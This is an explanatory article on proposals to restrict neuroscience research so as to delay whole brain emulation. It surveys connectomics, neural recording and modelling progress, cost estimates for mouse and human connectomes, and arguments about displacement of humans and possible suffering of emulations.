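# Restricting neuroscience research to delay whole brain emulation

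## What whole brain emulation is, and what it would mean to delay it

Whole brain emulation (WBE), popularly called "uploading", is a hypothetical technology for copying a brain into software. Someone would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model, which would then behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Some writers still think the prospect is risky enough to act on early, and they have proposed slowing the neuroscience that emulation depends on, so that it arrives later or never.

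The definition goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A connectome is a map of these connections in all or part of a brain, and connectomics is the work of making such maps. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, more than 100 trillion connections.

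### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. They contrast it with simulation, which only has to get the outward results right. Their formal version is short. Let a system have a state x(t), a rule f that carries the state forward under inputs I, and a function g that produces the outputs:

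x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No brain model will meet this standard exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two runs from almost identical starting points diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the model does something the brain itself might have done.

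*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

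Success also comes in degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale runs from a model that shows basic brain activity, such as sleep and waking, through one that behaves like a typical member of the species, to one recognisably like a single individual. Above that they place an emulation that could hold a human job, and then two levels, consciousness and personal identity, which they leave to philosophers. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. A working model of a smaller part, such as the retina, is a partial brain emulation.

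Today's AI systems are easy to confuse with whole brain emulations because they run on "neural networks", but the likeness is mostly in the name. Their parameters come from text and other files, while an emulation's would come from measurements of brain tissue. Schons therefore classes these systems as simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

Very large models of generic neurons are closer to whole brain emulation. Schons reports that researchers have run a basic model at human scale on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole human brain, so the fine wiring of any such model is assumed. A model based on average data for a species is also not a copy of any individual's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly write that a simulated animal built from general physiological data would not be "a true emulation".

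The term "digital twin" adds to the confusion. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, reserves it for a model of one living person that is continually updated with new measurements of that person's brain. An emulation does not need a living original, and would not have one if it were made by the route that Sandberg and Bostrom consider most practical.

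A brain-computer interface reads from a living brain or stimulates it, while the brain continues to do the thinking. The line between interfaces and emulation is not always clear, however. Carboncopies' *Your Questions are Welcome!* describes a prosthesis that accurately replaces part of one patient's brain as a partial brain emulation, with requirements "almost identical" to those of whole brain emulation. Carboncopies promotes emulation and has a reason to stress its medical side, but if the claim is even roughly right, it would be hard to restrict emulation research without also restricting work on such prostheses.

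### From a brain to a running model

The work falls into three steps, although authors divide them differently. Sandberg and Bostrom list scanning, interpretation and simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues treat neural recording, which measures activity in a living brain, as a separate step.

**Record and map the brain.** Recording has to come first, because mapping destroys the tissue. While the animal is alive, researchers record its neurons with electrodes, or with a microscope and indicators that fluoresce when a cell is active. After death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. The map alone is not enough. The connectome, or wiring diagram, of the worm *C. elegans* is 40 years old, and there is still no convincing digital worm. Davy Deng, an MIT researcher interviewed by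 the McGovern Institute, concludes from this that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

**Turn the data into a model.** Software traces every neuron through the stack of images (segmentation), and people correct its mistakes (proofreading). This produces a database of cells and synapses, to which modellers must add cell types, connection strengths and equations for how each kind of cell responds. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that people could emulate a brain if they knew its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, even if they remained largely ignorant of how the whole produces thought. They would still need some theory to know which data to collect.

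Researchers don't yet know how detailed an emulation must be. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants settled on a level of detail between models of individual neurons firing and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside them. They thought this would require images with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Whole brain emulation relies on the assumption that there is a level below which the details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they concede that emulation would be infeasible without it.

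**Running the model** takes memory, processors and fast links between them. It also takes a virtual or robotic body and surroundings for it to act in, because a brain with no senses or muscles has nothing to respond to. Researchers can then compare the model's behaviour and activity with what they recorded from the animal.

### Why the inputs are the target

No whole brain emulation exists today for a government to ban. Schons considers no existing brain model fully biologically accurate, not even of the worm. Respondents to the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) cited the field's track record as a reason not to expect emulations soon, and some doubt remained about whether they would ever be built.

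The research that exists today is precursor research, which people do mostly for other purposes but whose results emulation would also need. Anyone who wants to affect the date of emulation now has to act on this precursor research. Targeting self-described emulation researchers would achieve little. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, while the brain data they depend on come from a few thousand laboratories, according to Schons.

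Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap sorts the precursors to emulation by what drives their development. Mass markets drive computing, and would do so even without neuroscience. Microscopy, image processing and the mathematical modelling of neurons depend on research budgets and niche applications, so their funding is smaller and less steady. A last group looked relatively specific to emulation: handling large numbers of tissue blocks, scanning at high volume, and automatically identifying cell types, synapses and their properties. The roadmap describes this group as most in need of support, which suggests that restricting it might delay emulation. The list is old, however, and whether these fields still have so few other funders would need checking before anyone relied on it.

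### Four aims

People who talk about "stopping" or "slowing" emulation may want different things. Suppose a laboratory applies for money to map the entire connectome of a mouse.

Someone who wants to prevent emulation permanently should oppose the grant and every later one like it, in every country. Few people defend this as a practical goal. In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one participant says of timelines to human-level AI that "lengthening them to infinity does not seem to be an option". The essay's author, who opposes projects to build emulations, accepts the literal point but argues for a long delay. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, goes further in her interview with the McGovern Institute. She thinks it is impossible to stop people pursuing an idea once they have it, though she hopes they can build guardrails around how they pursue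 it.

Delaying emulation is less demanding than preventing it, because a delay can be worthwhile even if some research continues despite the restrictions and they eventually end. But aiming for delay makes the mouse grant harder to decide, because refusing it postpones emulation only if mapping would otherwise have been the bottleneck. If modelling neurons will take longer anyway, refusing the grant loses a mouse connectome without delaying emulation.

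A different aim is to change the order in which the inputs to emulation arrive, and people with this aim might want the laboratory to be funded. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, fears that researchers working toward emulation will first understand how the brain learns well enough to build a new kind of AI. He thinks that a complete map of the brain's connections, if it arrived before that understanding, would make it more realistic for emulation to come first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that connectomics may be an exception to its argument. So two people who both worry about how this research affects AI can disagree about whether the same grant would be helpful or harmful.

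The narrowest aim is to forbid only the running of human emulations. The mouse project could then go ahead, as could every later step except the last. This rule would restrict neuroscience the least and be the easiest to state. Its weakness is that the ban could become the only remaining obstacle to a human emulation. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a fictional company that has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and has spent years collecting detailed brain scans from human volunteers. If a ban on running the human model failed at that point, no missing science would slow anyone down.

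### Four means, and what exists now

The mouse laboratory could be restricted in several ways. A law could forbid the project regardless of who pays for it, but only within one country and only if legislators can define the forbidden work precisely enough for a court. A funder could attach a condition to its grants much more quickly, but the condition wouldn't bind anyone who finds money elsewhere. Limits on publication would allow the mapping to proceed but keep the data or methods from circulating. This would go against the field's habit of sharing data. Zanichelli and colleagues, for instance, released all the data behind their report for others to use.

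Professional norms work through reputation alone. The essay against emulation research argues that norms and stigma, together with a treaty, could set back dangerous AI work considerably, if not forever, because researchers would become afraid to share it. The other participant in that discussion finds this extraordinarily unlikely. Norms seem a poor basis for permanent prevention, since one well-funded dissenter would be enough to defeat them. A ban on running human emulations looks better suited to law, because running one is a definite act that somebody either has or has not committed.

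No law anywhere appears to restrict research on the grounds that it leads to emulation. There is no well-known case of a funder doing so either, but the terms of individual grants are much harder to survey than statutes, so there may be cases that are not widely known.

The nearest American proposal, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. They introduced the bill in September 2026 and it is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A working human emulation might meet that definition if a court accepted that it was an artificial intelligence, but a mouse connectome plainly would not. In the thought experiment about the fictional company, a similar gap keeps emulation research lawful during a pause on AI,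 because the rules restrict only models that score above a certain level on AI benchmarks.

Existing rules on neurotechnology take a different approach. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 12 November 2025, but it is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. UNESCO describes neurotechnologies as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system, which fits a brain-computer interface far better than slices of a dead mouse's brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative (2019), a large American funder of brain research, has a neuroethics roadmap. Its leading recommendation is to bring ethics and neuroscience closer together, which concerns how research is done and does not suggest stopping a line of work because of where it might lead.

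New funding is also going to related work. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) described a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The doubts it reported were about whether the model would be useful and whether it could be built.

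## The research that emulation needs, and how far it has come

Emulation needs several lines of research, which have advanced very unevenly. Researchers have mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly, synapse by synapse, but nobody has recorded the activity of all the neurons in any animal at once, not even in a worm with about 300 neurons. The fullest account of the field is the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, which covers worms, larval zebrafish, fruit flies, mice and humans.

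### Neuron classification

Two neurons with identical connections can respond differently to the same signal because they contain different molecules. Researchers catalogue types of neurons and their typical properties by measuring which genes each cell has switched on, tracing its shape and connections, and recording how it fires. The most precise way to record a single cell is the patch clamp, a glass pipette sealed onto the cell's membrane. It captures electrical changes within microseconds, but only from one or a few cells at a time.

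Modellers would use this catalogue to fill in properties that nobody has measured. If they know a neuron's type, they can give it the electrical properties of similar cells. In BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the worm *C. elegans*, only five simulated neurons were checked against patch-clamp recordings, and the others were assigned properties by functional group. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), who modelled part of the fly's visual system, used gene activity to infer which synapses excite the next cell and which inhibit it.

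The catalogue for the mouse is already extensive, especially for the cortex, but it is not yet linked to the wiring maps. Most connectomes show a neuron's shape and the neurons it connects to, but reveal little about its receptors and ion channels, which determine how strongly it responds. It is also unclear how much accuracy a model loses by treating all cells of one type as interchangeable.

### Rival routes to the wiring map

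The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them, connectomics researchers want images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points less than about 250 nanometres apart, so for decades the electron microscope was the only suitable instrument.

**Electron microscopy** is the established method. Technicians stain the preserved brain with heavy metals and scan it with a beam of electrons, one thin layer at a time. The resolution is more than sufficient, but the work is slow. The fastest machines split the beam into 91 smaller ones and average 100 to 200 million voxels per second, including downtime. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced instrument costs $0.5 million to $10 million to buy and $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run. Only a handful of facilities worldwide have several of the fastest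 machines. The microscopes also need temperature-controlled, vibration-free rooms, and Balwit estimates in *Barcoding Brains* that fitting these out can easily cost another $100,000 to $1 million.

**Expansion microscopy** enlarges the tissue instead of improving the microscope. Researchers soak a slice of brain in the ingredients of a gel much like the absorbent material in nappies. The gel forms inside the tissue and anchors its proteins. When they add water, the gel swells evenly in every direction and pulls the proteins apart without changing their arrangement. A light microscope can then distinguish features that were previously too close together.

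Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) showed that light microscopy of expanded tissue can be good enough for tracing neurons. Their method, LICONN, expands tissue about 16-fold, which gives an effective resolution of roughly 20 nanometres across the slice and 50 nanometres in depth. They imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, at 17 million voxels per second, on a standard confocal microscope. Their reconstruction was about as accurate as the best from electron microscopy. They could also stain particular proteins in the same tissue, so the map distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses and showed gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between cells that electron microscopy usually misses.

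LICONN is slow. At the rate of that demonstration, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for one of the fastest electron microscopes. A faster light microscope system, which costs $175,000 to $250,000, can image a whole expanded mouse brain in a day per colour, but its resolution of 250 nanometres or worse is far too coarse for this purpose. Nobody has yet combined that speed with LICONN's detail.

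**Protein barcodes** make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, uses harmless viruses to carry the genes for 18 protein tags into the brain of a living mouse. Each neuron makes a random subset of the tags. If every tag is either present or absent, there are 2^18, or about 262,000, possible combinations. After the mouse dies, researchers expand the tissue about fivefold and wash it with successive sets of coloured antibodies. Each antibody sticks to a particular tag. A fibre that disappears at a damaged spot and reappears hundreds of micrometres away still has the same combination of colours, so software can match the pieces.

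In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with a single colour of label. Getting the tags into every neuron is difficult. As an example of progress, Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches 5–20% of brain cells from the bloodstream. For human emulation, barcoding also has the drawback that only living cells can make the tags. A person would need gene delivery throughout the brain before death, and the method would not work on a brain that was already preserved.

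X-ray imaging is a less developed alternative. X-rays penetrate several millimetres of tissue, so the method requires far less slicing, but it usually needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-ray beams. SYNAPSE, a collaboration that coordinates roughly ten synchrotrons, aims to image an entire human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres. That would show where the cells and long fibres are, but not the individual synapses.

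Electron microscopy and X-ray imaging depend on rare and expensive machines, while LICONN and barcoding use microscopes that many biology laboratories own. If these light-based methods become the main way to map brains, the equipment will be much harder to track.

### Segmentation and proofreading

Segmentation software turns the stack of images into a three-dimensional shape for each neuron, and other software finds the synapses between them. Errors accumulate because neurons are long. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth, and a mistake in any of them can break the reconstructed fibre in two or fuse it with a neighbour. Proofreading accounted for about 95% of the cost of mapping the fly brain, according to Balwit.

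The labour per neuron has fallen quickly. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues traced the worm's neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs, and the project took 15 years. In 2018 an early reconstruction of 120 fly neurons needed 11.2 hours of work per neuron. FlyWire, the project that finished the female fly's brain in 2024, cut this to 19 minutes, although the whole brain still took 33 person-years. Human neurons are larger and more tangled. The best existing sample is about a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron, and the original release included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

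The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen along with the labour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. Balwit puts the cost of the fly connectome at more than $40 million for 140,000 neurons, or nearly $300 each. These figures come from different species and are partly expert guesses, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

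### Why the estimate for a mouse fell so far

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse. As summarised in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost a further $7–21 billion, and the entire project could take up to 17 years. The same essay now describes a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million.

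It attributes the change to three advances. Expansion microscopy removes the need for electron microscopes, and E11 Bio's barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. Nearly all the saving has to come from proofreading, because imaging made up no more than about 4% of Wellcome's total.

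There are good reasons to doubt the $100 million figure. It matches E11 Bio's own forecast for a method it is still developing, and Balwit notes that nobody yet knows how much labour barcodes will save. Even with PATHFINDER, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours, if the quoted rate refers to an hour of one person's work. Spending the entire $100 million on proofreaders would give them about $13 an hour and leave nothing for imaging.

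Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the latest software cuts proofreading costs to about the level of imaging costs, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre. If that held for a whole brain, Wellcome's imaging figure would imply a total of $400–600 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project's findings, lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing upwards of $100 million, but also gives $1 billion as the budget threshold for one. A few hundred million dollars seems a reasonable guess, and would still be a steep fall from $7 billion or more in a few years.

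### How large a human scan would be

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for scanning a human brain at this resolution, but the mouse figures allow a rough estimate. A human brain is about 1,200 cubic centimetres, 2,400 times the mouse brain volume used in these calculations.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes, running without interruption, could image a mouse brain at 10-nanometre resolution in about four years. A human brain would take 48,000 of them in the same time. At $3 million each, the machines alone would cost $144 billion. Elsewhere the same survey suggests that a mouse brain would need 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, which would raise the human figure to around 100,000. Using 20-nanometre voxels would cut the number of voxels to an eighth, and the 48,000 machines to about 6,000. LICONN at its demonstrated speed would need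 about 220,000 light microscopes.

Running the machines would take a large but imaginable staff. If one technician can look after ten microscopes, and each post takes five people to cover day and night, 48,000 machines would need 24,000 technicians.

Proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 14 million working years at the 19 minutes per neuron spent on the fly, or 150 million at the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts spent on human neurons. Ten thousand proofreaders working for ten years could spend about eight seconds on each neuron. A human connectome is therefore impossible unless software becomes accurate enough that almost no neurons need proofreading.

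The images would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes at 10-nanometre resolution, or more than a billion two-terabyte hard drives. Compression has shrunk electron-microscope images by up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, so storage looks like a less serious obstacle than labour.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* marks $100 billion as the budget threshold for a human connectome. That is a little over $1 per neuron, which its cost chart projects for about 2030. At the recent zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The $1 projection is better read as a target than a forecast, because it extends a trend from small animals to human neurons, which are much larger and more complicated.

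### Neural recording

A map shows where signals could go, but researchers have to watch a living brain to find out where they actually go. They usually use calcium imaging, which involves genetically modifying an animal so that its neurons glow when calcium rushes in, as it does when a neuron fires. The recordings help researchers set values that the map leaves open, such as how strongly a synapse acts, and also let them test the finished model.

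No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously with each cell distinguishable. Larval zebrafish come closest because they are transparent. Researchers have filmed about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain, but only about once per second, and some neurons fire many times in a second. For the worm, the figure is about half. In mice, researchers have filmed at most around a million neurons, or about 1% of the brain, twice a second. Filming neurons this way requires genetic modification, which is ruled out in humans for now, so researchers rely on electrodes. One thin probe can record about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery.

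Better equipment will help with some of this. Voltage imaging, which detects electrical changes directly, has recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at more than 200 frames per second, though so far only in a single fish. Recording from a mouse is harder because brain tissue scatters light, and even the best microscopes can image individual cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues see no current or easily foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse at a useful speed, barring speculative ideas such as spreading tiny wireless sensors through the brain. Dead tissue has no such limit, since researchers can slice it and image it for as long as they like. Mapping's lead over recording is therefore likely to grow with brain size.

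Recording neural activity is also not always enough, because different combinations of synapse strengths can produce the same activity, so a recording may fit many models equally well. Researchers can address this by switching on one neuron with light and measuring how the others respond. Randi and colleagues (2023) did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Biologists have identified hundreds of these chemicals, but sensors exist for only about 12 to 15 of the slower-acting ones.

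### Modelling and computing power

The simplest common brain models treat each neuron as a single point whose voltage rises with incoming signals, leaks away over time and resets after the neuron fires. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and track its ion channels. These may be more accurate, but they require researchers to measure or guess many more values.

The best-known whole-brain fly model, by Shiu and colleagues (2024), shows how far a simple approach can go. They took more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from the FlyWire map and set the strength of every connection with one rule:

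w = W × s × n

Here n is the number of synapses from one neuron to another, s is +1 if the sending neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and W is a constant for the whole brain. Only W was fitted, with its value chosen so that a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts reached about 80% of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. The model then correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming.

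This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the model leaves a lot out. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. It has no gap junctions, and it treats chemicals such as dopamine as simple excitation. The tests also concentrated on two well-studied circuits, so they reveal little about the rest of the brain.

Computing power is the least worrying requirement for emulating small animals, since one graphics processor can run an insect-sized brain of simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need about 0.1 petaflops (100 trillion operations per second), which one modern processor can deliver, and one to two terabytes of memory, which is more than the 288 gigabytes on the leading processor they cite. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need at least 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the combined memory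 of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 such processors. The links between those processors would have to carry a huge number of signals, and this traffic is hard to estimate without an accurate connectome.

Researchers at Fudan University in China built the human-scale model that ran at 1/120 of real speed. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, according to Asimov Press. The run covered about five minutes of brain time, which would have taken ten hours. It shows that computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, though not yet with realistic wiring.

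### A map is not an emulation

The worm's connectome is the oldest, so researchers have had the most time to test what a map of it can achieve. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project begun in 2011, produced a simulated worm that could crawl in a basic way, but signals passed only from the nervous system to the body. In BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, they pass in both directions. BAAIWorm simulates 136 neurons in detail, connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and reproduces the zigzag path by which a worm approaches a chemical it likes. Its developers adjusted the synapse strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings. The model does not cover the full nervous system or the worm's other behaviours, and none of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the worm relies on heavily.

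One obstacle is that the original connectome combines images from several worms, so it doesn't describe any particular one. Later work found that as many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Recordings of neural activity are also scarce. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for about 20 seconds. If their scaling trend holds, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

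The table summarises the state of each species, mostly as Zanichelli and colleagues reported it in September 2025.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Widest recording of single neurons | Notable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Complete, with about ten datasets | About half | 136 neurons; approaches a chemical source |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged and segmented; proofreading under way | About 80%, once per second | Separate circuits for eye movement and for swimming against a current |
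| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Upper part of the brain; deeper cells blur | Whole brain; feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2%) | About 1 million, twice per second | About 52,000 detailed neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre | About 100 on one probe | All neurons, with inferred wiring |

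Eon Systems made the boldest claim so far in March 2026, when it released a video of a simulated fly that moves its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The company, which hopes to emulate a mouse and eventually a human, called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", Futurism reported. Eon had connected the brain model by Shiu, now the company's senior scientist, to NeuroMechFly v2, a simulated fly body from a Swiss university. The brain model receives sensations from the body, and its output moves the body.

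NeuroMechFly, the simulated body, could walk and follow a scent under simpler controllers before Eon attached a brain model to it, so its walking is weak evidence that the copied wiring makes it walk. The FlyWire map also omits the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. Something other than the mapped neurons must therefore have turned the brain model's output into leg movements.

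Futurism's article quotes nobody outside the company on whether the result counts as an emulation. Standards in the field's literature suggest that it falls short. Asimov Press lists what any viable emulation must include: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. It finds no existing model with all of these. According to the 2025 survey, which Shiu also co-wrote, nobody had yet simulated a fly brain with every neuron at its natural resting activity. It would be more persuasive to silence particular neurons in the model and check whether its movements fail as a real fly's do. Shiu and colleagues ran tests of that kind on the brain model alone.

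In September 2026, Google Research and its partners published a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. The map includes the nerve cord, so a future model could trace a signal from the eye to the leg through mapped neurons.

Zebrafish may soon give modellers something even more useful, a record of both the wiring and the activity of nearly a whole vertebrate brain from one individual. Researchers filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and a team is now mapping the connectome of the same fish. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the map to be finished within about a year.

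The best combined dataset for the mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, where researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons and then mapped the tissue. The next projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. A modeller of the fly can usually check a doubtful neuron by experiment, but most neurons in a mouse will never be recorded. Modellers will have to infer their behaviour from their structure and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. This suggests that the mouse poses a different kind of problem, though Eon's co-founder argues that after the fly, the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind".

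### Data as the main barrier

According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the main barrier to better brain models is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. The evidence from small animals supports this. Computers can easily run a model of a worm's or fly's brain, and modellers have suitable equations, but they lack measurements of synapse strengths, chemical signals and activity across the whole brain. The paper's summary estimates that a project to emulate the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

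The finding is less clear for mammals. If recording a whole mouse brain is physically infeasible, more money for experiments will not supply all the missing data. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules that link structure to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to mammals. This still begins with collecting data, but it also needs an inference method that does not exist yet, and rules learned from a fish may not hold for a mouse.

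## Why some people want emulation delayed, and why others do not

Collecting the missing data would bring emulation closer, and it isn't obvious that this would be good. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, set out a case for delay in a 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* He was mainly worried that emulations would harm people. Other writers worry that emulations would be mistreated. Some think emulation should come as early as possible, and others think its timing hardly matters.

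### Displacement by fast copies

Baum starts by pointing out that an emulation could think faster than a person on fast enough hardware, and that its owner could copy it like any other file. A single uploaded brain could then become a vast population of very fast thinkers, and biological humans would probably not keep up.

He was responding to *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson ("em" is short for brain emulation). In Hanson's scenario, as Baum summarises it, ems dominate the world economy, some biological humans get by on their investments in em companies, and the rest die out. Hanson finds this acceptable because he expects ems to be smarter, more rational and generally more successful than people, and so a worthy replacement.

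Baum thinks Hanson's scenario is too optimistic about what would happen to humans. Ems clever enough to run the economy should also be able to take the investment income, and humans would then go extinct unless the ems gave them some sort of welfare. He also doubts that ems would be a worthy replacement for humans. If ems are not conscious, a world full of them would contain no experience. They might handle climate change and nuclear weapons better than people do, but Hanson imagines them living in a few giant cities, which a few large bombs could destroy.

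Baum finds the balance so unclear that he suggests there is a case for pausing neuroscience and imaging research until people understand whether uploading is a good idea. But he judges that in the near term the research's benefits for medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection probably outweigh the risks. He thinks some lines of research may eventually need restricting, but the essay does not support restricting connectomics today. Baum also counts progress in artificial intelligence as a benefit, while many people who now worry about emulation would count it as a harm.

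The pause Baum considers would be useful only if people learned something in the meantime, and he most wants to know whether uploads would be conscious. Neuroscience is one of the main ways to find out, so a broad slowdown in the field would delay the answer as well as the technology.

Displacement would also come from running emulations in huge numbers, which a law could limit directly. Baum focuses on earlier research because he thinks it may be too late to decide what to do with the technology once it exists. That fear is reasonable for something as easy to copy as a file, but it is a claim about enforcement that he does not argue for in any detail.

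### Harm to the emulations

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, realised as he left his office one evening that turning off his computer also deleted a neural network. He decided the network was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing as he walked, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*.

Researchers would probably emulate animals before they tried a human, and nobody knows whether an emulated mouse could feel pain. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) therefore proposed that researchers assume an emulated animal could have the same mental processes as the original, and treat it accordingly. They would need a good reason to pinch an emulated mouse's tail, just as they would with a living mouse.

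This principle applies only once an emulation is running, so it gives no reason to avoid mapping a dead mouse's brain. It may even favour the mapping, because virtual animals could eventually replace living ones in laboratories. But making the virtual animals accurate will probably require experiments on real ones, as Sandberg pointed out in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*.

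In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. Evolution already filled the world with suffering by producing nervous systems, and Metzinger fears a second explosion of suffering in machines, which could one day far outnumber people. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to hardware as well as to animals, so nobody can calculate the risk. He considers it unethical to take such a risk when the result could be enormous and irreversible. Better evidence could end the ban early or extend it.

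Metzinger lists four conditions that he thinks any suffering being must meet. It must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself. It must be capable of states that it wants to end, and it must experience those states as simply real, unaware that they are representations it could step back from. An engineer designing an AI from scratch might therefore be able to prevent suffering by leaving out one of the four. Someone emulating a human brain could not do this, because a copy without a human sense of self would be a failed copy. If Metzinger is right about the conditions, and if software can be conscious at all, his argument applies more strongly to emulation than to most other AI.

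A reply, *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), calls Metzinger's argument for a moratorium unsound as formulated because of a category error. It describes the feared outcome as human-like suffering on a global scale, although Metzinger allows that machines might suffer in ways people could not imagine. If a copy of a human brain felt anything, though, one would expect its suffering to be human-like.

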